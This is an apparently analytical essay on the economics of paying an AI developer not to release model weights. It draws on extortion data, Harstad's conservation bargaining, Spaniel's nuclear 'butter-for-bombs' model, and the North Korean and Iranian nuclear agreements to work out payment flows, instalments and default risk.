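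Victims seem to have reached the conclusion the model predicts. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows five mass thefts by the group CL0P. It estimates that nearly 25 per cent of victims paid in the first, in 2021, close to 20 per cent in the second and about 2.5 per cent in the third. Coveware recorded no payments in the fourth, in 2024. Part of this decline has other explanations. Many victims of the third theft could work out for themselves what the criminals had taken, and the data in the fourth was not very sensitive. But neither was true of the fifth theft, in 2025, which still had one of the lowest payment rates.

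Across all of Coveware's cases that involved only data theft, about 25 per cent of victims paid in the last quarter of 2025 and 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. These figures cover only its own clients, and distrust of the criminals is only one of the reasons it gives for victims not paying. Payment also doesn't release a company from its duty to notify people or protect it from lawsuits, concerns that don't apply to someone paying to keep weights private. Some victims with very sensitive files still pay a great deal. Payments by law firms helped push the average ransom in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.88 million, while the median was $150,000.

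Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands* cites a widely repeated finding from a 2024 survey by the security firm Cybereason that 78 per cent of victims who paid a ransom suffered a second attack. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second attack need not involve the same data, and the figure means little without the rate for victims who refused to pay.

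A lawful developer should be more reliable than these criminals, because it has a name and an address, can sign a contract that a court will enforce, and will probably want to deal with the payer again. The reported cases are also a biased sample, because a criminal who takes the money and keeps quiet doesn't make the news. None of these victims offered continuing payments, so their experience is evidence against a single payment, but we can't tell from it whether a stream would have worked.

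### The smallest flow that sustains restraint

For weights, the waiting condition is the same as the restraint condition, which requires the continuation value V(t) to be at least the release gain G(t). In Shavell and Spier's game, V is dp ÷ (1 − d), where p is the payment per period and d is the discount factor, and G is a constant b. If a period is a year and d is 1 ÷ (1 + r), the smallest sufficient payment is rb, or one year's interest on the gain.

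A release gain that changes needs a slightly longer calculation. Let p(t) be the rate of payment at time t, in dollars a year, and let r now be a continuous rate, so that a dollar due in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. (A continuous 10 per cent is about 10.5 per cent in ordinary annual terms.) The holdout can release now and gain G(t). Or it can wait for a short time Δ, collect p(t)Δ, and then release for whatever the gain has become. If G′(t) is the rate at which the gain is changing, the later release is worth about (1 − rΔ)(G(t) + G′(t)Δ) today. The holdout is indifferent when the two choices are equal. Leaving out the terms in Δ², which become negligible as Δ shrinks, this gives

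G(t) = p(t)Δ + G(t) − rG(t)Δ + G′(t)Δ,

and therefore

p(t) = rG(t) − G′(t).

The term rG(t) is the interest the holdout forgoes by waiting, since it could release now and earn a return on G(t). The term −G′(t) accounts for changes in the gain itself. When the gain is falling, −G′(t) is positive, and the payer must also compensate the holdout for what it loses by releasing later. A fading option therefore costs more each month, relative to its value at the time, than one that keeps its value.

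When the gain from release is rising, a smaller payment is enough to make the holdout wait. If r is 10 per cent and the gain is growing by 15 per cent a year, the holdout will wait without any payment, because release will be worth more later. This is little help to the payer, since the holdout will need a larger payment when the growth stops.

The flow p(t) is the minimum that the holdout must receive from all sources for as long as it withholds the weights. Some of it may come from customers. If p(t) is $100 million a year and the developer earns $60 million a year from hosted access that it would lose by releasing the weights, the payer has to add only $40 million a year. If that income is $100 million or more, the payer need not offer anything. Before making an offer, a payer should therefore find out how much of the developer's hosted income would survive a release.

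### A release gain of $1 billion

Suppose the release gain starts at $1 billion and the holdout discounts at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year. If the gain stays constant, G′(t) is zero and the flow is $100 million a year, or about $8.3 million a month. If the gain halves every six months, it falls at a continuous rate of about 139 per cent a year, and the flow starts at (0.10 + 1.39) × $1 billion, or about $1.49 billion a year.

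| Time since start | Release gain, halving every six months | Payment per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $124 million |
| 6 months | $500 million | $62 million |
| 1 year | $250 million | $31 million |
| 2 years | $62.5 million | $7.7 million |

The holdout whose gain fades receives 12.4 per cent of the current gain each month, compared with 0.83 per cent for the holdout whose gain is constant. Almost all of the difference compensates for lost value. During the first month, the gain falls by about $109 million, while the forgone interest is only about $8 million. After about 23 months, the monthly payment to the holdout with the fading gain falls below the $8.3 million paid to the other.

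The two streams nevertheless have the same present value. Adding up the discounted payments from the start to time T gives

G(0) − e^(−rT)G(T).

As T grows, the second term approaches zero in both cases and the total approaches G(0), which is $1 billion. A model that loses its value quickly costs as much to keep private as one that never loses any, but the money is due much sooner. The first year accounts for $774 million of the $1 billion if the gain fades, but only $95 million if it stays constant. The same calculation can start at any later date, so the present value of the remaining payments always equals the release gain at that time. A payer deciding whether to continue can compare that figure with the harm a release would do then.

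A billion dollars covers only one model. If the developer finishes a similar one every six months, which is about Moonshot's recent pace, each adds payments worth $1 billion on the day it is ready. Once the agreement has run for a few years, the payer owes about $248 million a month just after each new model: $124 million for that model, $62 million for the one before, and half as much again for each earlier one. Payments average about $2.1 billion a year, and their total present value is about $20.5 billion. These figures overstate the cost if a developer that publishes its newest model would gain little by publishing the previous one as well. Even so, a payer who budgets for a single model will run out of money soon after the next one appears.

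### Holdouts that fit the formula badly

The release gain covers everything the holdout cares about, including things with no market price. Commey writes a private laboratory's objective as its profit minus χ times the discounted harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. If release would bring a profit of $1.2 billion and do $2 billion of harm, a laboratory with χ at 0.1 has a release gain of $1 billion, and one with χ at 0.6 has none. A conscientious developer therefore needs little or no payment, and so does one that expects to be held liable, because liability raises χ.

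If a developer believes in openness on principle, that belief adds to its gain from release, and this part of the gain may never fade. Suppose the belief makes release worth an extra $500 million to the developer, on top of the fading commercial gain of $1 billion. At 10 per cent, the developer must be paid an extra $50 million a year, or about $4.2 million a month, for ever. After three years, offsetting the commercial gain takes only about $1.9 million a month, so most of the money goes to offsetting the belief, even though few people still want the model. Some people would not accept any sum to act against their beliefs, so no stream of payments will restrain them.

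A holdout that needs cash now has a high discount rate. At a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, restraint costs $500 million a year instead of $100 million if the gain is constant. If the gain halves every six months, the initial payment rises only from $124 million to $157 million a month, because most of it already compensated for lost value. For a payer who discounts at 10 per cent, the present cost is $5 billion for the constant stream and about $1.27 billion for the fading one. An urgent need for cash therefore raises the cost most when the gain lasts. The payments may also reduce that need, since a start-up with enough money for the year can be patient.

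Payments can also lead the recipient to demand more. Schwarz and Sonin allow for transfers that strengthen a potential aggressor and so raise what it could win in a war. In one of their examples, war is worth 1 a year to an aggressor that has received nothing, but the yearly payments must rise until they level off at about 1.62. In another, both sides are averse to risk and the aggressor's yearly winnings from war always exceed its current payment by 2. That example has no peaceful equilibrium, because the payer prefers an early war to payments that keep growing. Existing weights don't improve when their owner gets richer, so for a developer this effect would work mainly through the next model. A laboratory that spends its payments on chips may train a stronger model and demand more for not releasing it.

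The formula also assumes that a holdout can't extract any money if releasing would leave it worse off, because its threat isn't credible. Schwarz and Sonin show that this assumption can fail when the threatener can take small risks. They give the example of the Chevalier d'Éon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat who held secret letters about his king's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them would have ruined him, so the court ignored his demands. He then printed a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence, and the king granted him an allowance.

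A developer could do something similar by giving the weights to more outside testers, each of whom might leak them. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $50 million, the payments it wants are worth $200 million, and adding one more group of testers carries a 5 per cent risk of a leak. If taking that risk restores the payments, the developer can expect 0.95 × $200 million − 0.05 × $50 million, or $187.5 million, compared with nothing if it doesn't take the risk. A holdout that does want to release the weights could use the same tactic to get more than the smallest flow. An agreement that forbids unapproved copies therefore limits the holdout's bargaining power as well as the risk of a leak.

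A sudden rise in the release gain is the most serious difficulty, because the smallest flow keeps V(t) exactly equal to G(t) at every moment and so leaves no margin. If a rival's failure lifts a constant gain from $1 billion to $1.2 billion overnight, the promised payments are still worth $1 billion and the holdout does better to publish. The payer would have to raise the flow from $100 million to $120 million a year before the holdout acts, and it may not know that the gain has risen. It can ask the holdout, but a holdout paid according to its release gain has an incentive to exaggerate.

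If both sides know that such a rise is possible, the payer can offer less before it happens. A 25 per cent chance each year that the gain will rise by 20 per cent is worth $50 million a year to a holdout that waits, so the payer could offer $50 million a year instead of $100 million. After the rise, however, the payer would have to pay $120 million a year or see the weights published. Paying $120 million a year from the start would keep V at $1.2 billion and cover a rise of that size, at an extra cost of $200 million in present value. Backloading, which holds part of the money until later, can also build up a margin, but the holdout then has to trust the payer for a larger sum.

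## Whether the payer will keep paying

The smallest flow of payments that could keep a holdout waiting will do so only if the holdout expects it to continue. The payer benefits every day the weights stay private, whether or not it has paid for that day. It is therefore always tempted to delay the next payment, and a holdout that notices this may release the weights rather than wait.

### A buyer in no hurry

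In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2013), the economist Bård Harstad analyses this temptation for tropical forests. He defines a conservation good as one that the buyer doesn't want to consume, but wants to stop the owner from consuming. Unlike a car buyer, who has no use of the car until the sale, a country that wants a foreign forest to stand already has the benefit, and loses it only if the owner fells the trees.

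His game has one forest owner and one buyer. In each period the buyer decides whether to approach the owner and pay a price P, which makes the forest safe and ends the game. If the buyer doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut the forest down. If the owner cuts it down, the owner gains C, the buyer loses E and the game ends. If neither acts, they face the same choices in the next period. P lies between C and E, so both would gain from a sale.

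If there were only one period, the buyer would pay, because the owner would otherwise fell the trees. With repeated periods, an owner who is sure of a sale next period will wait for it, since P is more than C, and a buyer who knows this has no reason to pay now. But if the buyer never paid, the owner would fell the trees at once, and the buyer would rather have paid. So neither certain payment nor certain refusal is consistent with how the owner would respond.

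The remaining equilibrium is in mixed strategies, in which each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting. To derive the rates in continuous time, let b be the yearly rate at which the buyer pays, c the yearly rate at which the owner cuts down the trees, and r their shared discount rate.

- An owner who waits for a sale expects bP ÷ (r + b). This equals C when b = rC ÷ (P − C).
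- A buyer who never pays expects to lose cE ÷ (r + c). This equals P when c = rP ÷ (E − P).

For weights, C is the release gain and E is the harm the payer fears. If the gain is $1 billion, the harm $3 billion, the price $2 billion and the discount rate 10 per cent, the payer pays at a rate of 0.10 a year and the holdout releases at a rate of 0.20. The standoff lasts three years and four months on average and ends in a release two-thirds of the time, although a sale on the first day would have left each side $1 billion better off.

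This can happen without either side deliberately acting at random. Harstad reinterprets the randomness as the owner felling a fraction of the forest each year, but that doesn't work for weights. A more plausible interpretation for weights is that each side's gains and costs vary a little in ways the other can't see, so its timing looks random to the other side.

The game has better equilibria if the players' behaviour can depend on the date. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and the same prices, the holdout could threaten to release today if unpaid, and after that only on every seventh anniversary. The payer would pay today, because waiting would mean a release. Harstad doubts that such a deadline would hold. If the payer missed it, both sides would be better off moving the deadline than letting the release go ahead, and the payer knows that in advance. The same doubt applies to the bargain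 in Shavell and Spier's game, where a victim who misses one payment never pays again.

### Price, harm and the number of payers

The price matters more than one might expect. Each row below uses an assumed release gain of $1 billion and an assumed discount rate of 10 per cent.

| Price | Harm from release | Payer's yearly rate | Holdout's yearly rate | Chance of ending in release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
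| $1.1 billion | $3 billion | 1.00 | 0.06 | 5% |
| $2 billion | $3 billion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 67% |
| $2 billion | $9 billion | 0.10 | 0.03 | 22% |
| $5 billion | $9 billion | 0.025 | 0.125 | 83% |

If the price stays at $2 billion, greater harm from a release makes a release less likely. But a holdout that knows how much the payer fears a release can bargain for a higher price. If the two split the surplus equally, a harm of $3 billion gives a price of $2 billion, and a harm of $9 billion gives a price of $5 billion. At the higher price, even a small chance of payment keeps the holdout waiting, and the payer takes advantage of this by being less likely to pay. Greater harm can therefore make a release more likely in the end.

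The qualification "in the end" matters for weights because both sides act more slowly when the harm is greater. After two years, the chance that the holdout has released is 22 per cent with the $9 billion harm and 30 per cent with the $3 billion harm. The order reverses only after about nine years, long after most models will have lost their importance.

Harstad also finds that the owner gains nothing by making conservation more valuable to the buyer, because a higher price brings a lower chance of payment. The owner does gain by making logging more profitable. A developer in the owner's position would line up partners and customers for an open release, even if it hoped never to release the weights.

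The holdout releases at a higher rate when there are more potential payers. If two governments would each suffer the $3 billion harm, each hopes that the other will pay, and the holdout has to release at a rate of 0.30 instead of 0.20 before either is willing to pay. With very many governments the release rate approaches 0.40, while the rate at which somebody pays remains 0.10. However, Harstad considers this equilibrium unstable. If one government becomes slightly more likely to pay, the others stop trying, which leaves a single active payer in the original standoff.

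### Renting restraint

Harstad finds the same temptation when a buyer rents conservation, paying the owner to leave the forest alone for a fixed time. With yearly contracts, a discount factor of 0.9 and a gain of $1 billion, the outcome depends on the rent.

If the rent is between $100 million and about $111 million a year, the holdout accepts it but would release the weights as soon as the payer missed a year, because the future rent is too small to be worth waiting for. The payer therefore pays every year. At a rent of $200 million, the holdout would rather wait for the payer to resume paying. The payer then pays in only 56 per cent of years, and the holdout releases the weights in one in six of the years without payment. The holdout still receives an average of about $111 million a year, so it gains nothing from the higher rent, and the weights are more likely to be released.

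Paying more than the minimum thus weakens the threat that keeps the payer paying. In the same example, a rent of $120 million would lead the payer to skip payment in about 7 per cent of years. But a margin above the minimum also protects against a sudden rise in the release gain.

Buying ends the standoff for good, whereas renting restarts it each time a contract expires. But under a rental the owner keeps protecting the forest, which may be much cheaper than having a distant buyer protect it. In the example with a $3 billion harm, if the two sides split the surplus equally, a one-year rental beats a purchase only if protection would cost the buyer more than about $1.65 billion. For a ten-year rental, the threshold is about $450 million. The published version of *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, Harstad (2016), gives the general condition that renting is better when both the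 value of felling and the buyer's protection cost are large. He thinks this explains why countries buy conservation at home, as national parks, and rent it abroad.

### Where weights differ from forests

The central premise fits weights well. Someone who pays for non-release usually wants nothing from the model except that it stay private.

Buying suits model weights poorly because a payer that takes delivery of them can't be sure that the developer has kept no copy, whereas a forest's buyer can fence it off. Payment for restraint is therefore always a rental, and in Harstad's rental market, the good is eventually lost if the rent is above the minimum. Weights can avoid this outcome only if the gain from releasing them disappears first.

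Harstad's basic game also keeps the gain constant. If the gain fades, the same reasoning gives a payment rate of (rC − C′) ÷ (P − C), where C′ is the rate at which the gain is changing. The numerator is the smallest flow from the previous section. If the $1 billion gain halves every six months, the holdout will wait only if it expects payment at a rate of about 1.5 a year, compared with 0.10 for a constant gain. The payer has another reason to delay, because it expects the price to fall along with the gain. To offset this, the holdout has to release at a rate of about 0.9 a year. These are the initial rates with a $2 billion price that the two sides keep renegotiating. They suggest that a standoff over a new model would end in payment or release within months.

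An owner of something divisible can also show that its threat is serious by carrying out part of it. Harstad recalls the legend of the woman who offered nine books of prophecy to the last king of Rome, burned three when he refused and three more when he laughed, and then sold him the rest at the original price. Releasing a third of a model would have no effect, but a developer could show that it was willing to act by publishing one of its lesser models, which would hurt the payer less than releasing a better one.

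Harstad's analysis fits AI weights least well when there are several holdouts. It considers forests that matter independently of one another, and forests of which the buyer needs only one to survive. In the second case, all but one of the owners cut theirs down immediately. Neither case matches AI models of equal capability, because the payer needs every one of them to stay private.

### Nuclear bargains that last

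William Spaniel, a political scientist, reached a more hopeful conclusion about a similar problem. In the acknowledgments of *Bargaining over the Bomb*, he recalls watching Barack Obama offer Iran concessions in 2009 and setting out to show in a paper why such offers must fail. His model instead showed that they could work.

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models bargaining between a rising state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would lose influence if it did. The two bargain over an unlimited number of periods, and building is costly. The rising state doesn't build, and gets nothing for its restraint, if the rival can credibly threaten a preventive war (an attack to stop the programme) or if the weapons cost more than they are worth. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions in line with the value of the programme, and the rising state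 accepts.

The rival keeps making concessions because the rising state would start building weapons if they stopped. The surplus they share is the money not spent on weapons. Suppose the weapons would cost the rising state $1 billion to build and let it extract another $300 million a year from its rival for ever. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the programme is worth $3 billion − $1 billion, or $2 billion, so $200 million a year is enough to stop it. The rival pays $200 million a year instead of losing $300 million, so it saves $100 million a year for as long as the agreement lasts. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), which discusses an early version of the model, says that Spaniel assumed for simplicity that nobody could build weapons in secret.

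On this account, the agreement lasts because the recipient remains able to break it. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford, Spaniel (2016) explained that a state that expects to lose its ability to build nuclear weapons also expects its rival to stop paying at that point, so it may build them while it still can. A developer could face the same choice when a competitor is about to publish an equal model. It expects both its payments and its potential gain from releasing its own model to end soon, so it has a reason to publish first. The payer can prevent this only by paying enough, soon enough, to make up for the expected loss.

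In Bas and Coe's theory of nuclear deals, agreements are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the other side believes it is close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. A laboratory that expects a large offer for a finished model could likewise turn down a smaller offer not to train it.

### Why the two models disagree

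The payer always pays in Spaniel's model but often doesn't in Harstad's, even though the other side can act at any time in both. The difference comes mainly from how much the payer gives and whether it can avoid negotiating.

In Spaniel's model, concessions match the value of the programme, so a state that loses them has nothing to gain by waiting. In Harstad's, the price exceeds the owner's gain, so the owner is willing to tolerate a delay in payment. At low prices the two models give the same result, because Harstad's buyer also pays at once.

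The price in turn depends on what happens if talks fail. Harstad assumes that the owner then fells immediately, which lets it bargain for a share of the surplus. He shows that if a failed negotiation instead left the owner no more likely to fell than before, the price would drop to what the owner would gain from felling, and the buyer would certainly pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Harstad (2011), the owner names the price. He notes there that his result would not hold if the buyer had some bargaining power, unless there were several buyers, talks were costly or a failed negotiation made felling more likely.

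Harstad's buyer can also choose never to approach the owner. If it had to negotiate, he writes, the two would trivially reach an immediate agreement. A government that doesn't want to discuss payment can ignore a laboratory's letter, but it would find an announced release date harder to ignore. Getting the government to negotiate isn't enough if the laboratory can then raise its price.

For weights, Spaniel's result is therefore more likely to hold if the payer makes a standing public offer at or just above the smallest flow and pays it automatically. Harstad's is more likely to hold if the parties negotiate each renewal and the holdout can demand a share of the harm it would cause. Spaniel's model fits weights less well in one respect, because its surplus comes from saving the cost of building a bomb, which is slow and expensive, whereas uploading a file takes almost no time or money. A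 bargain is then possible only if the payer would lose more from the release than the holdout would gain.

### What default costs the holdout

The payer defaults if it stops paying even though the holdout has kept its side of the agreement. Whether a holdout charges an unreliable payer more depends on whether the payer owes it anything.

Under pay-as-you-go, the payer compensates the holdout for each short period of waiting as it passes. Suppose the payer stops for good at a yearly rate h. At the end of each period the holdout can still release for whatever the gain has become, whether the payer has stopped or not. The default rate therefore drops out of the comparison between releasing now and waiting, and the smallest flow is still

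p(t) = rG(t) − G′(t).

A holdout that demanded a premium for the payer's unreliability would be asking for compensation for a loss it doesn't suffer.

Now suppose that the payer also owes the holdout a sum A for past restraint, and that the holdout will lose this sum if the payer defaults. The holdout needs interest on A at rate r for the delay and at rate h for the risk. A debt that remains unpaid for T years has to grow to

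A × e^((r + h)T).

To settle a $100 million debt in three years, a reliable payer has to promise about $135 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent. A payer that defaults at a rate of 20 per cent a year has to promise about $246 million, because it has only a 55 per cent chance of lasting that long.

In practice, even pay-as-you-go involves small debts. A holdout paid at the end of each month can lose one month's payment. It may also wait to see whether a late payment arrives, which costs it far more when the gain is fading. For the $1 billion gain in the earlier table, an unpaid first month costs the holdout about $117 million if the gain halves every six months and about $8 million if it stays constant. A payer could exploit this by always paying a little late, so the payer should pay in advance when the gain is fading.

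The payer may also default just as the holdout loses its gain from releasing, because when another developer publishes an equal model, the payer no longer has a reason to pay and the holdout no longer has anything to gain by releasing its own. The holdout will want compensation for that risk, but the risk comes from the competitor and would exist even with a perfectly reliable payer, so it belongs in the expected change of G(t).

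Default can still harm the payer. A payer that defaults at a rate of 20 per cent a year buys five years of restraint on average, and the recipient may release the weights soon afterwards. Harstad describes villagers in the Solomon Islands who agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group. They received little of the money and retaliated by killing as many as 900 dolphins.

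A missed payment is also hard to interpret. The payer may want to leave, or its legislature may only be late with the budget. In other settings the recipient can respond in proportion, and the response can be reversed. When the United States fell behind on its tribute to the Barbary states of North Africa, the dispute led to a war that ended in 1815. Payments can resume after a war ends. A developer can't release its weights for a month as a warning, so it has to choose between tolerating the missed payment and ending the agreement for good.

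### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The closest parallel to a continuing payment for restraint is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon under international inspection, and later dismantle it. The United States agreed to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was finished, North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it was giving up.

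The oil resembled pay-as-you-go, and the reactors were a large deferred reward. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), a dissertation on states that use nuclear technology as a bargaining chip, says Washington knew that the North Korean regime for a time needed the energy imports to survive. This dependence gave the regime a strong reason to keep the freeze while the oil was coming.

An international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan delivered the oil, though often late. Congress, which had not voted on the agreement, attached conditions to the American contribution. The reactors fell much further behind. Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before the target date for the whole project. Washington was also slow to lift economic sanctions, and the two countries never established the full diplomatic relations the agreement had envisaged.

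North Korea kept the plutonium freeze for eight years but secretly pursued uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. In October 2002 American officials said the North Koreans had admitted this in a meeting, which North Korea later denied. The consortium suspended its oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and soon restarted its reactor. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

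Critics of the agreement say North Korea took the benefits and cheated. Its defenders reply that North Korea turned to enrichment as insurance when the promised benefits did not arrive on time. They add that the Bush administration, which had disliked the agreement from the start, gave up a working freeze because of a programme that was still far from producing a weapon. The order of events doesn't settle the dispute, because the enrichment effort seems to have begun in the late 1990s, when the reactors were already late but the oil was still arriving. Each side may have been hedging against a default by the other, and in doing so confirmed the other's suspicion.

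The end of the agreement fits Spaniel's mechanism fairly well, since the payments stopped and North Korea resumed its plutonium work within months. It had received oil for eight years in exchange for its restraint, but it never got the reactors it was owed. Volpe concludes that Washington must deliver the agreed benefits throughout such an agreement to avoid giving the other side an excuse to cheat. The parallel with weights is weaker on secrecy. North Korea could enrich uranium secretly, while an open release of weights is public by definition. Only a covert transfer of weights would be as hard to detect.

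### Ways to bind the payer

A legislature can appropriate the money in advance, so that each year's payment doesn't need a new vote. How much this helps depends on how fast the release gain fades. If the gain halves every six months, a two-year appropriation would cover about 95 per cent of the present value of all the payments. If the gain is constant, it would cover only about 18 per cent. Congress can take back appropriated money that the government has not yet committed, so the holdout is better protected if a third party already has the money. Every other laboratory can also see from a large public fund how much the payer is prepared to spend.

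Several payers can share the cost, as they did in North Korea, but this makes the payments less reliable if every share is necessary. If three governments each have a 10 per cent chance of dropping out in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that all three pay is only 73 per cent. If each promised to cover the others' shares, the chance that at least one remained would be 99.9 per cent. But that guarantee brings back the problem that Harstad found with several buyers, because each government can leave the others to pay. Without the guarantee, and if the total is only just enough to maintain restraint, each government knows that withholding its share will end the restraint. The parties therefore have to choose between insuring against a member that cannot pay and giving each member a strong incentive to pay.

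A treaty makes default more politically damaging and is harder to abandon quietly than an executive agreement such as the Agreed Framework. But under the US Constitution, the Senate alone approves treaties, while both houses of Congress must appropriate the money, so the United States could ratify a treaty and later fail to fund it. Presidents also withdraw from treaties, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A private developer can't be a party to a treaty, so it would need a contract with the payer. A foreign developer may be reluctant to rely on the paying government's courts to enforce that contract, particularly after Washington restricted access to two American models at short notice in June 2026.

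Automatic payment goes furthest towards removing the temptation in Harstad's model, because the payer no longer decides each month whether to pay. A permanent appropriation, like the one that covers interest on the US national debt, would release the money unless an independent body certified that the holdout had broken the agreement. The legislature could still repeal the law, but it would have to act openly, and the holdout would have some warning. However, payments would also continue when they shouldn't, such as after a covert transfer that nobody could prove. They would continue even if a competitor had an equal model, unless the agreement listed that as a reason to end payment. Each such exception protects the payer from waste, but it also gives a payer that has grown tired of the agreement an excuse to stop paying.

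## Paying in instalments

The smallest flow of payments, p(t), is continuous, but governments and firms pay in lumps, or instalments. An agreement can make each instalment due either by date or by milestone. An instalment by date falls due on an agreed day if no trigger has occurred. An instalment by milestone falls due when an inspector confirms that the recipient has finished a task, such as deleting the copies of the weights that its outside testers hold.

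Paying on set dates works better than paying at milestones for withholding weights, because the weights have to be withheld continuously. A developer that reaches a milestone keeps the money even if it releases the weights the next day. Milestones are useful for tasks that the holdout has to do only once, and the money for those tasks should be added to the dated instalments. If part of the minimum needed to keep the holdout from releasing the weights depended on a task, and the holdout fell behind on it, the remaining payments would be too small.

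### Payment at the end of each period

Take the $1 billion example again, in which the release gain halves every six months and the holdout discounts at 10 per cent a year, and suppose the payer pays every quarter. A holdout that releases at the start of a quarter can invest the gain, so by the end it has the gain plus a quarter's interest. A holdout that waits has the instalment, plus whatever it could still gain by releasing then. If Δ is the length of the period in years, the smallest instalment that makes waiting as good as releasing in period k is

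P(k) = e^(rΔ) × G((k − 1)Δ) − G(kΔ).

With r at 0.10 and Δ at 0.25, e^(rΔ) is about 1.0253. The first instalment is therefore 1.0253 × $1,000 million − $707 million, or about $318 million.

| Quarter | Release gain at start | Release gain at end | Instalment at quarter's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $707 million | $318 million |
| 2 | $707 million | $500 million | $225 million |
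| 3 | $500 million | $354 million | $159 million |
| 4 | $354 million | $250 million | $113 million |

If the gain stayed at $1 billion, each instalment would be about $25 million.

Paying the same sums at the start of each quarter would fail on the first day. The holdout would receive the first payment of $318 million and could keep it whatever it did next. Releasing the weights immediately would then gain it $1 billion. Waiting three months would bring the second payment of $225 million and a release gain of $707 million, which together are worth only about $909 million today, so it would release the weights immediately.

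Early payment protects the holdout against a payer that is always a little late. The payer can offer that protection and still give the holdout a reason to wait by depositing the money with a third party at the start of the quarter, which then pays the holdout at the end.

Paying at the end of each quarter also means that a holdout's net loss from releasing grows during the quarter and falls to zero on payday. A holdout that releases on the last day of the first quarter gives up $318 million. A day later it has that money and loses nothing on balance by releasing, because the remaining instalments are worth only as much as the gain from release. A sudden rise in that gain is therefore most dangerous just after a payment.

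Longer payment periods give a larger cushion. A single payment at the end of the first year would have to be about $855 million, and the holdout would need to trust the payer for the full amount. With monthly payments, the holdout never has more than about $117 million at stake.

### Trust in small steps

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for dividing an exchange into parts in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to give first, because the other might then keep its money. If they instead take turns making many small contributions, each risks only one at a time. Each also has a reason to continue, because cheating would end the exchange. Schelling adds that parties facing a large issue can practise on minor ones first, to show each other that they understand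 the value of being trusted.

The payer can divide its side of a weights agreement in this way, but the holdout can divide its side only in part. Each quarter of waiting is a small contribution, but a release breaks the agreement all at once. Someone who cheats in the Red Cross exchange saves one contribution, whereas a developer that releases the weights in the tenth quarter gets all the remaining gain and does all the harm. Small instalments therefore limit how much money the payer can lose, but not how much harm it can suffer.

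Instalments also reveal more about the payer than about the holdout. A payer that is losing interest may pay a week late or a little short, which warns the holdout before it has lost much. A developer gives no such warning before a release. Nine quarters without a release show that releasing has not yet been worth more to the developer than waiting, but they are a poor guide to what it will do if the gain from releasing suddenly doubles. Trying the arrangement on a less capable model first has the same weakness, since a developer that intends to publish its best model has good reason to comply until then.

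Schelling recognised that his method of splitting a threat into a series of smaller ones works only if both the forbidden act and the punishment can be divided. If the act can't be divided, he suggests punishing the steps that lead up to it. For example, a man who wants to kick a dog should face a modest penalty for each step he takes towards it, even though his distance from the dog doesn't matter in itself.

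For weights, those steps might include announcing a release date or giving a copy to a hosting company or another group of testers. The agreement could deduct, for example, $5 million from the next instalment for each step. The instalments would have to exceed the minimum by enough to cover the deductions, or the penalty itself would make release the better choice. The deductions also would not apply to a developer that skipped these steps and uploaded the file. But a developer that wants a well-supported launch usually has to involve other companies beforehand.

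Small deductions also help against a holdout that breaks the agreement gradually. Schelling notes that a party under threat can act in small steps if the other side has only one large punishment, because no single step seems to justify using it. For example, a developer could publish a small derived model that scores slightly above the agreed limit. If the payer could respond only by ending all payments, doing so would also end the restraint on the large model, so the developer would know that the payer was unlikely to respond.

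### Iran's frozen oil money

The interim nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Plan of Action, paid for restraint in small steps. Iran signed it in November 2013 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, and it took effect on 20 January 2014 for an initial six months. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent. It had been enriching some to nearly 20 per cent, which takes relatively little further work to bring to weapons grade. Iran had to dilute half of its stock of this uranium within three months and convert the rest to an oxide within six, according to the White House summary in USIP's *White House: Details of Implementing Iran Nuclear Deal* (2014). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) alone was responsible for verifying the nuclear measures.

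In return, Iran received some relief from sanctions and $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen in foreign banks. The money came in eight instalments between 1 February and 20 July 2014. Six were $550 million each and had fixed dates, though the last, on the final day of the six months, also required Iran to have met all its commitments. The other two were $450 million each, together about a fifth of the money, and depended on the dilution. Iran had to be halfway through it for the March payment and finished for the April one.

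Iran took its most important steps at the start. Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan* quotes an official as saying that much of the plan was front-loaded to 20 January. According to the Arms Control Association's list of completed actions, the IAEA reported that day that Iran had stopped enriching uranium to near 20 per cent and had disconnected the linked centrifuges it had used for this. Iran therefore stopped first and received the money afterwards, which is the order someone paying for restraint would want.

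Iran was late with one task, a plant for converting its low-enriched uranium. It had planned to open the plant in December 2013 but didn't finish it until May 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action*. Meanwhile, its stock of this uranium grew from about 7,600 to 8,475 kilograms. The delay didn't break the agreement, because the limit on that stock applied only at the end of the six months. By July, the US government and the IAEA had concluded that Iran had carried out its commitments, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014).

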